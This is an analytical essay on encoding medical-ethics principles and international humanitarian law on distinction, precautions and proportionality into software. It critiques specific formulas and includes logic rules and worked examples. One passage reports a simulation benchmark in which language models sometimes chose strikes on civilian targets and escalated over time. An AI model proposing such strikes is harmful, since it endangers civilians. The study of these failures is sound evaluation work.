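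METHAD did not reach this answer at first. Its output in such cases was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high, so it favoured treating competent patients against their will. Meier and colleagues explain that in most of their training cases, a large benefit with few side effects coincided with a recommendation to treat. To correct this, they added variations in which autonomy determined the recommendation. The 92% accuracy in the table was presumably measured after this correction, so it is weaker evidence than the same accuracy would be on a problem the team had not already noticed.

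A single node with invented weights shows why a system that adds up competing considerations can easily make this error. If a large benefit has a weight of +4 and a competent refusal has a weight of −3, the total is 1, which the S-shaped function turns into 0.73, so the node recommends treatment. If the benefit is half as large, the total is −1 and the output is 0.27, so the node recommends against treatment. The refusal therefore prevails when little is at stake but not when the patient's life is, although the right to refuse is supposed to hold in both cases. Changing the refusal's weight to −8 would fix this by lowering the output for the large benefit to about 0.02, but the next round of training could change the weight again.

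A logical rule would be more dependable here. The program could first check whether a competent adult is refusing treatment for herself, advise against treatment if so, and use the weights only for the remaining cases. The rule has to be limited to refusals. Meier and colleagues give the example of a programmer writing a rule that doctors should follow any competent adult's treatment preferences, but that rule would also oblige doctors to provide futile treatment on request.

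Language models can make a similar mistake with the same principles. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) discusses a ChatGPT answer, published in 2023, about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that she and her baby need. ChatGPT went through the four principles one by one but, according to Meier, implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake alone would be ethically equivalent to overriding it for the baby's sake as well. He thinks non-maleficence may outweigh her autonomy only in the second situation. One answer from an early model is no guide to current ones, but it shows that naming all four principles doesn't ensure sensible weighing.

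The example also shows that training labels can be contestable. The English Court of Appeal held in 1998 that a competent pregnant woman may refuse treatment even if the unborn child's life depends on it. A program trained with Meier's view as the label would therefore sometimes recommend actions that English law forbids.

### The commentaries and the missing principle

On the project's website, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 published responses to the program. Coin and Dubljević (2022) argue in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* that the program is biased towards treatment. They point out that its output has no neutral midpoint, and that the program in effect evaluates outcomes twice, once under beneficence and once under non-maleficence. They add that many inputs are subjective, so two users could get different advice about the same patient.

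The midpoint is easy to fix, for instance by sending every case between 0.4 and 0.6 to the ethics committee. Counting outcomes twice seems to explain a bias better, since life expectancy and quality of life count under two principles and the patient's wishes under only one. Training can compensate by giving autonomy more weight, but only if the training set contains enough cases where autonomy should take priority, and the initial set did not. The objection to subjective inputs applies equally to MedEthEx. A hospital could measure how much these inputs vary by having several nurses enter the same cases independently.

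In another commentary, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou call METHAD a case of "technical sweetness", meaning that the team built it because it was attractive to build, without explaining why ethical advice needs such a tool. In its reply, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, the team separates criticism of how it developed METHAD from the question of whether anyone should use such systems. In the original article, the team had already ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future and suggested using METHAD to train students or give informal guidance in minor cases. Meier still holds that people should make the real decisions for now.

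METHAD's most basic omission is justice. Meier and colleagues explain that libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories differ on how to distribute medical resources fairly, and that countries' health systems follow different theories. To include justice, they would have had to choose one. They left it to the user to decide questions such as whether a treatment costs too much.

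In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) disagree, arguing that social, economic and political considerations are inseparable from the other factors in an ethical judgment, and that an algorithm which omits justice is unethical. They seem right that the omission isn't neutral. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, METHAD can recommend intensive care for both, which does little to help the doctor choose between them. Distribution hardly matters in many other cases, such as whether to honour an advance directive, and in those a program without a theory of justice may be better than one with the wrong theory. The danger is that a user may not know which kind of case she has. The interface could at least ask whether treating this patient would deprive another of care, and give no recommendation if the answer is yes.

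MedEthEx also leaves out justice, since it scores only three duties. The omission matters less there because the dilemma involves only one patient's refusal of treatment.

### Deriving limits from the form of reasons

Hooker and Kim try to do without verdicts. They start from the idea, dating back to Kant, that acting differs from merely behaving because an agent acts for reasons. An action plan, in their terms, combines a set of reasons with the action they support, such as "if the patient has an infection and this drug will cure it, prescribe the drug". Reasons are universal, so an agent who takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that they justify it for everyone to whom they apply.

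This leads to the generalisation test. For an agent a with reasons C and action A, a plan passes only if:

```
◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )
```

The arrow ⇒ means that someone treats the reasons as sufficient for the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Together, these mean that the agent must be able to rationally believe that her reasons could still apply, and that she could still act on them, if everyone with the same reasons acted on them too.

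Hooker and Kim apply the test to an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with his boss and turns on the siren. His reasons are that it's important to be on time, that he will be late without the siren, and that he can get away with using it. The plan fails because if every driver with these reasons did the same, the city would start monitoring sirens and nobody would get away with it. However, a narrower plan that mentions only meetings with one's boss in heavy traffic would pass, because such occasions are too rare for the city to respond. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description of the plan that is true to the agent's reasoning. A person has to find that description, and a programmer who wants a plan to pass has a motive to describe it narrowly.

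They then take up one of the Andersons' own cases. A patient is supposed to take a drug at a set time to make her slightly more comfortable. A machine reminds her, but she doesn't want to take it, and the machine can either notify a supervisor or not. The Andersons score notifying 0 for non-maleficence, 1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, and score not notifying 0, −1 and 2, and they hold that the machine should not notify the supervisor.

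Hooker and Kim assume that both options pass the generalisation test. Notifying probably does, since supervisors could still help patients if every machine reported every refusal. It might fail if patients responded by hiding their pills, because the machines could then no longer detect who had refused. Whether patients would do this is a question of fact. In Kim and colleagues' approach, ethical principles determine which factual statement has to be true for a plan to be acceptable, and observation or machine learning determines whether it is true.

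The outcome depends on a different test, respect for autonomy, which forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans. Notifying a supervisor doesn't prevent the patient from doing anything she plans to do. She may dislike it, but a preference is not a plan of action, so Hooker and Kim find no violation of autonomy. They also assume that notifying brings more benefit, so their principles favour it. This contradicts the verdict on which the Andersons trained their system.

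To show how the test could matter, they change the case so that notification costs the patient some privileges, and propose this rule:

```
consented_to_notification(b)  AND  NOT took_medication(b)   ⇒   notify
```

A patient might plan to use her privileges if she takes the drug, or plan to use them if she has neither taken it nor consented to notification. The rule applies only if she has not taken the drug and has consented to notification, so it interferes with neither plan. Without the condition about consent, the rule would interfere with the second plan.

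The proof is valid, but it is of little use for a patient who consented on admission and has since changed her mind. Hooker and Kim hold that a rational patient who has consented no longer has a plan to keep her privileges. The consent rule for treatment had the condition `NOT withdrawn`, and an encoder should add it here too.

Their definition of autonomy is also narrower than the one doctors use. If a doctor tells a patient's sister about an abortion, this may not interfere with any of the patient's plans. The disclosure would probably fail the generalisation test, because patients would stop confiding in doctors who talked. That is the right answer for an odd reason, since the disclosure wrongs the patient in ways that go beyond its effect on other patients' trust.

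Hooker and Kim claim that their approach does not rely on moral intuition. It does avoid intuitive verdicts on cases, which answers the complaint about biased ethicists. But someone still has to judge whether to accept the principles and what counts as interference, a concept they deliberately leave unanalysed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend their choice of principles. A hospital that doubts its ethicists' intuitions has no obvious reason to trust a disputed theory of rational action more.

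### Do autonomy and welfare share a scale?

Hooker and Kim have a further objection to scoring duties. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 to rule out the testimony. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. It makes no sense for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

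The objection is a good one against systems that add scores, but MedEthEx's learned rule compares each duty with its own threshold. A refusal with a = −3 fails the condition a ≥ −2 however large b is, so the rule treats full autonomy as a limit on what benefits can justify, as Hooker and Kim want. Subtracting scores for the same duty does assume that differences on that duty's scale are meaningful, but this is much weaker than assuming that one unit of autonomy is worth one unit of health.

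METHAD combines its principles in a weighted sum, and its early mistakes about competent refusals resemble the manager's case on a smaller scale. Hooker and Kim instead apply the principles in order. A plan must first pass the tests of generalisation and autonomy, and only then does the agent choose the option with the greatest total benefit. This order avoids having to decide how much welfare would justify a loss of autonomy. The last stage still raises a question of justice, because maximising total benefit is itself a theory of distribution. Kim and colleagues mention giving priority to the worst off as an alternative, but use the simple sum for convenience.

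Limits also have a drawback, because a small difference in the facts can reverse the conclusion. In MedEthEx, a patient who is just short of fully autonomous falls under a different rule from one who is just above the line, even if their lives depend equally on the treatment. METHAD's four levels of capacity and continuous output make this transition smoother. Hooker and Kim's limits also handle risk poorly. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who brakes for a pedestrian while another car follows closely, and find no violation of the second driver's autonomy because he might escape injury, "even if this is improbable". By the same reasoning, a doctor could, without a patient's consent, give her a drug that kills nine people in ten, since she might survive and carry out her plans. Only the comparison of benefits would count against it, and the program needs numbers again to make that comparison.

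Some of these numbers can come from the patient. METHAD has a slider for how much she values a longer life against a better one, and nobody is better placed to set it. She can't set the weight of autonomy against beneficence in the same way, because when doctors consider overriding her refusal, the question is how much her own view should count, and her answer would be part of that view. A legislature, a court or a hospital has to set that weight or limit. An encoder who uses a genetic algorithm to derive it from 69 textbook cases leaves the decision to whoever chose the cases.

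## Encoding distinction and precautions in attack

The states that drafted Additional Protocol I settled many conflicts between norms in advance, unlike Beauchamp and Childress. The treaty's rules on distinction specify whom an attacker must spare, when a person loses that protection and what to assume in case of doubt. Someone encoding these rules can therefore take most of the priorities among them from the text.

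### Whom an attacker may target

Six defeasible rules cover the core of the law on attacking people:

```
p1:  (always)               =>  civilian(x)
p2:  in_armed_forces(x)     =>  NOT civilian(x)
a1:  civilian(x)            =>  FORBIDDEN: attack x
a2:  NOT civilian(x)        =>  PERMITTED: attack x
a3:  direct_part_now(x)     =>  PERMITTED: attack x
a4:  hors_de_combat(x)      =>  FORBIDDEN: attack x

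priorities:  p2 > p1,   a3 > a1,   a4 > a2,   a4 > a3
```

Here `in_armed_forces` is short for the categories of fighters that Article 50(1) lists. Rules p1 and p2 are constitutive and come from that article. Rules a1 and a3 come from Article 51, which protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Rule a4 comes from Article 41, on people who are hors de combat (out of the fight because of capture, surrender or incapacity). Rule a2 is an inference from Article 48, which restricts operations to military objectives.

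| Facts about x | Civilian? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Forbidden (a1) |
| Serves in the enemy's armed forces | No | Permitted (a2) |
| The same, and has surrendered | No | Forbidden (a4) |
| In no armed force, but firing at a patrol | Yes | Permitted (a3) |
| The same person, now unconscious | Yes | Forbidden (a1 and a4) |

"Permitted" means only that distinction does not prohibit the attack. Precautions and proportionality still apply. The encoder also needs a rule for military medics and chaplains, who would otherwise fall under a2 although the law protects them.

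### The presumption of civilian status

The presumption in Article 50(1) that a person of doubtful status is a civilian translates naturally into a default rule. Since p1 has no conditions, the program treats everyone as a civilian until it can prove the condition of p2, so a missing fact leads to the cautious conclusion.

The default works less well once there is some evidence, because doubt can remain in law, while in the logic `in_armed_forces(x)` is either among the facts or not. Suppose image-recognition software correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. In a market with 50 fighters among 1,000 people, it flags about 48 fighters and 48 civilians, so a flagged person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. In a trench with 950 soldiers and 50 civilians, the same software flags about 900 soldiers and two or three civilians. Entering every flag as a fact would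 remove the presumption of civilian status from everyone flagged in the market, where people need it most. The encoder has to decide how much doubt the law tolerates, and she can't determine from the software's error rates alone whether a case meets that standard.

States don't agree on the standard either. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where substantial doubt remains, and that the presumption would not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. An encoding of the British position could therefore produce a different result on the same facts from one that follows the Protocol's text alone.

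### Direct participation

Rule a3 rests on the hardest predicate. The Protocol doesn't define direct participation, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL, published guidance in 2009 with three criteria. An act must meet all of them:

```
direct_part_now(x)  IF   x is carrying out act e
                    AND  harm_threshold(e)
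                    AND  direct_causation(e)
                    AND  belligerent_nexus(e)
```

To meet the harm threshold, the act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. For direct causation, the act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, must cause the harm in one causal step. For belligerent nexus, the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict and harm another.

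Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that a machine can often detect direct participation in hostilities by recognising whether a person is armed and where the weapon is pointing. This test works for a gunman firing at a patrol. It probably fails for a shopkeeper who aims a rifle at soldiers looting his shop. A camera would record the same posture, but he is defending himself and not supporting the other side, so his act lacks the nexus that direct participation requires.

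Wood accepts that other forms of participation are hard to see. A lookout, or a man directing mortar fire by mobile phone, can be taking a direct part in hostilities, but from a distance he looks like anyone else making a call. Wood describes a conservative policy of treating such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence. The encoding already follows this policy, because a3 does not apply without proof of the three criteria.

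The program also has to establish when an act of participation begins and ends, because civilians lose protection only while they participate. The ICRC counts travel to and from an attack as part of the act. It also holds that members of an organised armed group are not civilians while they have a continuous combat function. In a civil war, the encoder would have to add these members to p2 and then find evidence of a person's function on a day when he isn't fighting.

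### Surrender, injury and the duty to look

Article 41 defines the predicate in a4 fairly fully:

```
hors_de_combat(x)  IF   ( in_enemy_power(x)
                          OR  clearly_expresses_surrender(x)
                          OR  incapacitated_and_defenceless(x) )
                   AND  not hostile_act(x)
                   AND  not attempts_escape(x)
```

Wood argues that the law requires an enemy to express the intention to surrender clearly, for example by raising his hands or a white flag, and that software can learn to recognise such signals. Wood is replying to critics of autonomous weapons, who often object that machines can't read intentions. This reading of Article 41 seems right, and it makes surrender easier to encode than belligerent nexus.

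However, missing facts have the opposite effect here, because the rules permit more attacks when the sensors are worse. If the program has no information about a stranger, it forbids the attack under p1 and a1. But if it has only the information that someone is an enemy soldier, it permits the attack under a2, whether he is fighting or has his hands up behind a wall that the camera can't see through.

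Article 41 also protects a person who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances. Wood infers that the duty varies with the information reasonably available, so infantry clearing a trench must notice a wounded man whom a pilot could not. This test alone would let a commander reduce his duties by sending a machine that detects less. Wood partly closes this gap by requiring attackers either to be able to recognise incapacity or to operate under limits that rule out attacks unless the enemy is clearly still able to fight. An encoder could add that requirement to a2 as a condition, such as `confirmed_able_to_fight(x)`.

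The duties in Article 57 help too, because they oblige attackers to look and to react to what they find:

```
v1:  planned_attack(a)
       =>  OBLIGATORY: do everything feasible to verify the target of a
v2:  attack(a), target_turns_out_to_be_protected(a)
       =>  OBLIGATORY: cancel or suspend a
v3:  attack(a), may_affect_civilians(a), circumstances_permit(a)
       =>  OBLIGATORY: give effective advance warning
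```

Defeasible logic suits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack because new information can override an earlier permission, but withdrawing permission helps only while someone can still stop the attack. The rules do not define "feasible" or "circumstances permit", so the duties to take feasible precautions and to give advance warning specify what kind of action a commander must take but not how much.

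### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known early attempt to build such rules into a machine, in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) recounts his case for trying. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which soldiers returning from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. He argued that robots would not act out of anger or fear, and that they need only do better than soldiers.

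Arkin's "ethical governor" checks each proposed use of force against prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the mission's orders. It permits force only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, which is stricter than permitting any attack that no rule forbids.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, it blocked an attack on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The demonstration showed that software can apply constraints to a proposed attack. But in a simulator the programmers can supply the facts about who is present and where, so the result is little evidence that a real aircraft could tell fighters from mourners.

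### A framework with two parts

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022), a workshop paper, proposes a framework that separates facts from legal tests. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers develop it further in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). They start from NATO's targeting procedure, the steps commanders follow before using force, and identify the point at which each legal test applies.

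The "cognitive" part, which may use machine learning, lists the available options, predicts the possible results of each with their probabilities, and scores those results for military advantage and civilian welfare. It then averages each option's scores, weighted by probability. A strike with an 80% chance of harming nobody and a 20% chance of killing ten people thus has two expected deaths, the same as a strike that is certain to kill two.

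The "reasoning" part applies explicit tests to these figures, so that investigators can later see why an option passed. One test implements Article 57(3), and others cover proportionality, minimising harm, weapons treaties and the commander's own goals. An option must pass every test. If several options pass, the program ranks them by military advantage, and if none does, no lawful attack meets the goals.

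Distinction is not among these tests, and the workshop paper lists no module for it. The journal version adds a module that removes options aimed at unlawful targets before scoring, but Zurek and colleagues assume that this function exists. They expect software to soon manage easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but concede that identifying direct participation in hostilities is much harder.

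A framework paper may reasonably assume a component, but here the assumption covers nearly everything in rules p1 to a4. It also weakens the claim to transparency, because an investigator cannot inspect why a single function returned "lawful target". Recognition software could supply `in_armed_forces` and `clearly_expresses_surrender` separately, and explicit rules could then be used to derive whether the target is lawful. Neither list of modules includes a module for warnings.

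*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model and an experimental verification of a system that controls compliance. The journal article cites experimental work from that year as verifying some of its tests. Such an experiment can show that the program applies its formulas consistently to the numbers it receives. Kwik and colleagues call for further checks through statistical tests of each factual module on its intended task and a legal review of the formulas.

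### Choosing between targets under Article 57(3)

Article 57(3) shows why the formulas need a legal review. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, he must select the one whose attack endangers civilians least. The workshop paper prints this formula, here in words:

```
IF    advantage(x) is similar to advantage(y)
AND   harm(x) < harm(y)
THEN  select x
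ELSE  select y
```

Suppose x has an advantage of 9 and a harm of 1, while y has an advantage of 3 and a harm of 5. The advantages are not similar, so the condition fails and the program selects y, which achieves less and harms more civilians. If the encoder swaps the labels, the same formula selects the better target. The word "else" causes this error, because Article 57(3) doesn't apply when the advantages aren't similar. In that case, the program should select nothing and leave the choice to the other tests.

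Kwik and colleagues don't discuss this result, which follows from the formula as printed. Their description of the module is sound because it only filters out options that cause more harm for the same advantage. The journal version turns that description into a formula without an "else". An option fails if another has equal advantage and is better for civilians.

But requiring equal advantage is too strict. If x has an advantage of 8.00 and a harm of 1, and y has an advantage of 8.01 and a harm of 9, the formula doesn't compare them and both pass. Scores calculated from probabilities will hardly ever be exactly equal, so this test would rarely exclude anything. The framework's separate test for minimising harm would reject y. However, Zurek and colleagues intend commanders to be able to delegate single tests, and a commander who delegated only this one would not have that protection.

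The obvious repair is to count advantages as similar when they differ by no more than some tolerance, say 0.5. Consider three bridges on an enemy supply route:

| Bridge | Advantage | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 1 |
| B | 8.4 | 2 |
| C | 8.8 | 3 |

A is similar to B, and B is similar to C, but A and C are 0.8 apart. If the program compares all pairs at once, A eliminates B and B eliminates C, which leaves only A. If it deletes B before it considers C, both A and C remain. The treaty doesn't determine which procedure is right. An encoder could avoid the problem by sorting advantages into fixed bands, but two bridges whose advantages fall just on either side of a boundary would then not be compared, as happened with 8.00 and 8.01.

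### Schieman's three objections

Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, argues that following the law is much harder for a machine than people assume. His first objection is that law mixes rules that prescribe one act in one situation with abstract rules, and prohibitions with permissions. This objection is his weakest against an encoding, because labelling rules by kind is routine. Rules p1 to a4 already combine a presumption, an exception to it, two bans and two permissions.

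The second objection concerns the meaning of "reasonable". Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and Schieman points out that this could be very restrictive or very permissive, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Since the word depends on social norms, its meaning may also differ between communities. Encoding doesn't remove this difficulty, and v1 has it too.

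Third, no rule applies in isolation. Schieman cites a 1907 regulation that forbids killing enemies "treacherously". A 1956 US Army manual interprets it as a ban on assassination, which nobody could derive from the sentence alone. He also describes rules of engagement that let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even when these seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A program that makes protection depend on a red cross emblem would leave those vehicles exposed, while one that makes it depend on medical use would need someone to judge that use from a distance. An encoder can write down either interpretation once she knows of it, but someone has to supply interpretations like the 1956 manual's because the program can't derive them from the rule.

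Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that commanders need only machines that behave lawfully, whether or not they follow rules. He worries, though, that a machine trained on lawful conduct would learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, perhaps "don't target civilians, other things being equal", and that nobody could check which rule it had learned. It might also fail in situations unlike those in its training data. An explicit rule such as a1 answers the first worry, since anyone can read that it has no such qualification. But the ban protects only people whom the machine classifies correctly, and if a trained classifier does the classifying, Schieman's concerns apply to the classifier.

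### Weapons or their uses

Wood argues that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. He challenges many critics' premise that a weapon violates distinction if it can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. A bomb can't tell them apart either, and the person who uses it has to aim it at a military objective. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for armoured vehicles may be lawful in a desert but unlawful near a building site.

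Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. He supposes that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, and three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and obligatory if the alternative is the bomb, since attackers must minimise incidental harm.

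Under the encoding, whether the drone violates a1 depends on what counts as an attack. If each shot is an attack on a person, the drone violates a1 every time it fires at a cleaner. If the only attack is the commander's decision to send the drone to the building, the cleaners' deaths are incidental harm and a1 never applies to them. Wood takes the second view, arguing that only agents can attack and that a drone merely executes a process. On that view, the rules inside the drone serve as precautions, and its mistakes about individuals are not breaches of distinction.

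The comparison with the bomb is persuasive about the number of deaths. But a commander who knows that the drone will pick out cleaners and shoot them is harder to defend than Wood allows, since selecting those people is part of how the weapon works. There is also a third option, which is to restrict the drone to people in uniform. By Wood's own figures, uniforms are enough to identify every soldier in the building, so recognising weapons adds only civilian deaths. If the commander can impose this restriction, the duty to minimise harm seems to require it.

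The law does address weapons to some extent. States must review each new weapon for legality before using it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, and Article 51(4) bans attacks with means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that some autonomous weapons may be indiscriminate by nature, particularly those whose machine learning changes their behaviour after activation, so that users can't predict or explain what they will do.

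Wood replies that a weapon has to be predictable enough for the particular mission, not predictable in general. Kwik and colleagues support him with the example of the Scud missile. Many condemned Iraq for firing these inaccurate missiles at Israeli cities, yet such a weapon might pass a legal review if its designers intended it only for places without civilians. The two positions overlap, because a system that is unpredictable everywhere would fail Wood's test for every mission. They differ more over how many systems are that unpredictable, which is an empirical question.

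### Testing language models on targeting

Some of that evidence concerns language models, which armed forces are considering as advisers to commanders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three commercially developed models. In every run, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions for each country every turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

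| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | about 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 |

If the models used all 252 choices in a run (6 × 14 × 3), LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets about 1.4% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice. So the models mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably. They also became less restrained as a crisis went on. The average number of deaths that Drinkall's scale assigns to a dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with one question at a time could miss this change.

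Drinkall acknowledges that a menu with so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. All three models are now outdated, and the results don't show how a version adapted for military use would behave. He also stresses that IHL binds only humans, so the figures measure how often a model proposes a strike that would risk a violation if a person approved it.

The benchmark doesn't test the hard part of distinction, because every target on the menu is described unambiguously and nobody surrenders or makes a suspicious phone call. A single explicit rule against strikes on civilian objects would therefore have blocked every civilian strike in all 90 runs. It would not have determined whether the dual-use strikes, which were far more common, were lawful. Under Article 52(2), a power station is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction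 offers a definite military advantage at the time. A menu entry that reads "electric power facility" doesn't include the information needed to judge either condition.

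## Encoding proportionality in attack

A power station that meets both conditions of Article 52(2) is a lawful target, but an attack on it can still be unlawful because of the harm to people who live near it or depend on it. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An encoder can easily write `excessive(h, m)` as a predicate, but the program needs a way to determine whether it holds. Researchers have proposed formulas for this, and ways to do without one.

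### Three judgments in one rule

In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Zając (2023) divides the proportionality judgment into three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do these tasks at different times, so software could do one and officers the other two.

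Harm is the easiest of the three to compute. Armed forces use software to predict what an explosion will do to nearby buildings, and Zając describes this prediction as physics, not ethics. But someone has to choose which effects to count. In his example, a strike on a bridge also damages a power plant, and during the blackout people die of treatable illnesses because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. He counts these deaths but acknowledges that some lawyers may read the law differently.

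The choice of software can also affect which harm a commander foresees. In *Deciding under algorithms*, the legal researcher Geairon (2026) argues that decision-support systems change how armed forces apply the idea of foreseeable harm, though not the legal rules themselves. A commander whose software shows that an attack would cut power to a hospital can hardly claim that deaths there were unforeseeable. If the software leaves out such effects, the commander may never consider them.

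Military advantage is harder to put into numbers because it depends on the commander's plan. As Zając points out, destroying one tank may matter little unless the tank blocks the road chosen for an offensive. But he thinks the advantage must be one that a reasonable commander would see. Otherwise, an officer who placed enormous value on a useless hill could justify almost any number of deaths to take it.

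### Harm divided by advantage

Kwik and colleagues, whose framework runs explicit legal tests on scores for harm and advantage, propose this test for the third judgment:

```
IF    harm(x) / advantage(x) <= p
THEN  x is lawful
ELSE  x is unlawful
```

The threshold p is the most harm that the program accepts per unit of advantage. With p set at 0.5, two options that cause the same harm get different results:

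| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Lawful |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Unlawful |

This direction is correct because the same harm is easier to justify when more depends on the attack. "Lawful" here means only that the option passes the proportionality test.

In the journal version, Zurek and colleagues replace harm with a score for the welfare of civilians, which is inversely proportional to the harm. They print the test as follows:

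```
IF    advantage(x) <= p * civilian_value(x)
THEN  x passes
```

Suppose that civilian value is 1 divided by harm and that p is 10. Options A and B both have a civilian value of 0.5, so the limit on advantage is 5 for each. Option A has an advantage of 8 and fails, while option B has an advantage of 2 and passes. The printed test therefore rejects the more advantageous of two attacks that cause the same harm.

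No other positive value of p would fix this. For a given level of harm, the right-hand side is fixed, so a larger advantage can only turn a pass into a failure. Zurek and colleagues don't mention the reversal, which appears when numbers are put into the formula as printed. They correctly describe the intended rule in prose as a ban on attacks whose harm is excessive for the advantage, so the formula looks like a slip. Requiring advantage times civilian value to be at least 2 would restore the workshop rule with p at 0.5. A would then score 4 and pass, and B would score 1 and fail.

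The faulty formula gives a definite answer for any two numbers, and a theorem prover could confirm that a system always obeys it. Neither fact would reveal the mistake, but checking one case with an obvious answer does. This also supports Zurek and colleagues' decision to keep the legal tests explicit, because a reader can find the error by hand. The same error inside a trained network would be much harder to locate.

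### Least harm or best ratio

An attack that passes the proportionality test may still be unlawful, because Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible steps to minimise incidental harm. Kwik and colleagues encode this duty by selecting the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is not always the option with the least harm:

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
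|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The formula selects C, which causes twice as much harm as D.

Kwik and colleagues defend the ratio by appealing to the word "feasible". Commanders don't have to do the impossible, and may consider whether the operation will succeed. If a precaution would sacrifice too much military advantage, they may choose an option that better balances precaution and advantage.

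That is a good reason to reject D only if D would not achieve what the commander needs. Suppose the advantage scores are hours of delay to an enemy column, and the commander needs four hours to evacuate a village. D is then sufficient, and C causes avoidable harm to gain six hours she doesn't need. A more faithful rule would select the least harmful of the options that achieve the commander's goal. This would be a small change, because the framework already contains a test for the commander's goals. A commander could still exclude D by asking for five hours, but she would have to record that goal, and an investigator could ask why she needed the fifth hour.

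The order of the tests in the journal version is also a problem. The program compares the ratios of all the options, including those that fail other tests, and accepts only options that pass every test. Suppose option E has an advantage of 1 and a harm of 0.1, option F has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2, and the commander needs an advantage of at least 5. E has the better ratio, so F fails the minimisation test, but E fails the test for goals. The program then reports that no lawful attack would achieve the goal, although F might be lawful. The same error occurs if the option with the best ratio uses a banned weapon. Removing options that are illegal or cannot achieve the goal before comparing ratios would solve both problems.

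### Where the threshold comes from

Neither paper gives a value for p, and the treaty doesn't contain one. A value for p also has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales for harm and advantage. If an encoder scores advantage out of 100 instead of 10 and leaves p unchanged, the program will permit ten times as much harm for the same attack.

With a single ratio, acceptable harm also grows in proportion to advantage, without limit. With p at 0.5, an advantage of 2,000 would justify a harm of 1,000. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol reads the ban on excessive damage as also banning extensive damage, which would require an absolute cap in addition to p. Zając follows the lawyer Yoram Dinstein in rejecting this reading, so the encoder has to decide whether to include a cap.

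Software for prosecutors would need a higher threshold than software for commanders, because the statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a war crime only if the harm would be "clearly excessive". In doubtful cases, according to Zając, the law in practice lets an attack go ahead unless it is clearly excessive. Adil Haque, however, thinks that soldiers should refrain unless an attack is clearly proportionate, because harming civilians is wrong unless something justifies it. Haque's view is about ethics, but an armed force could adopt it as policy by choosing a lower p.

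Lawyers usually take the standard from the reasonable military commander, but Zurek and colleagues accept that this does not produce one number. In their example, the enemy's high command is meeting in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. Equally reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack, and one who decides to attack acts lawfully as long as the weighing was not unreasonable.

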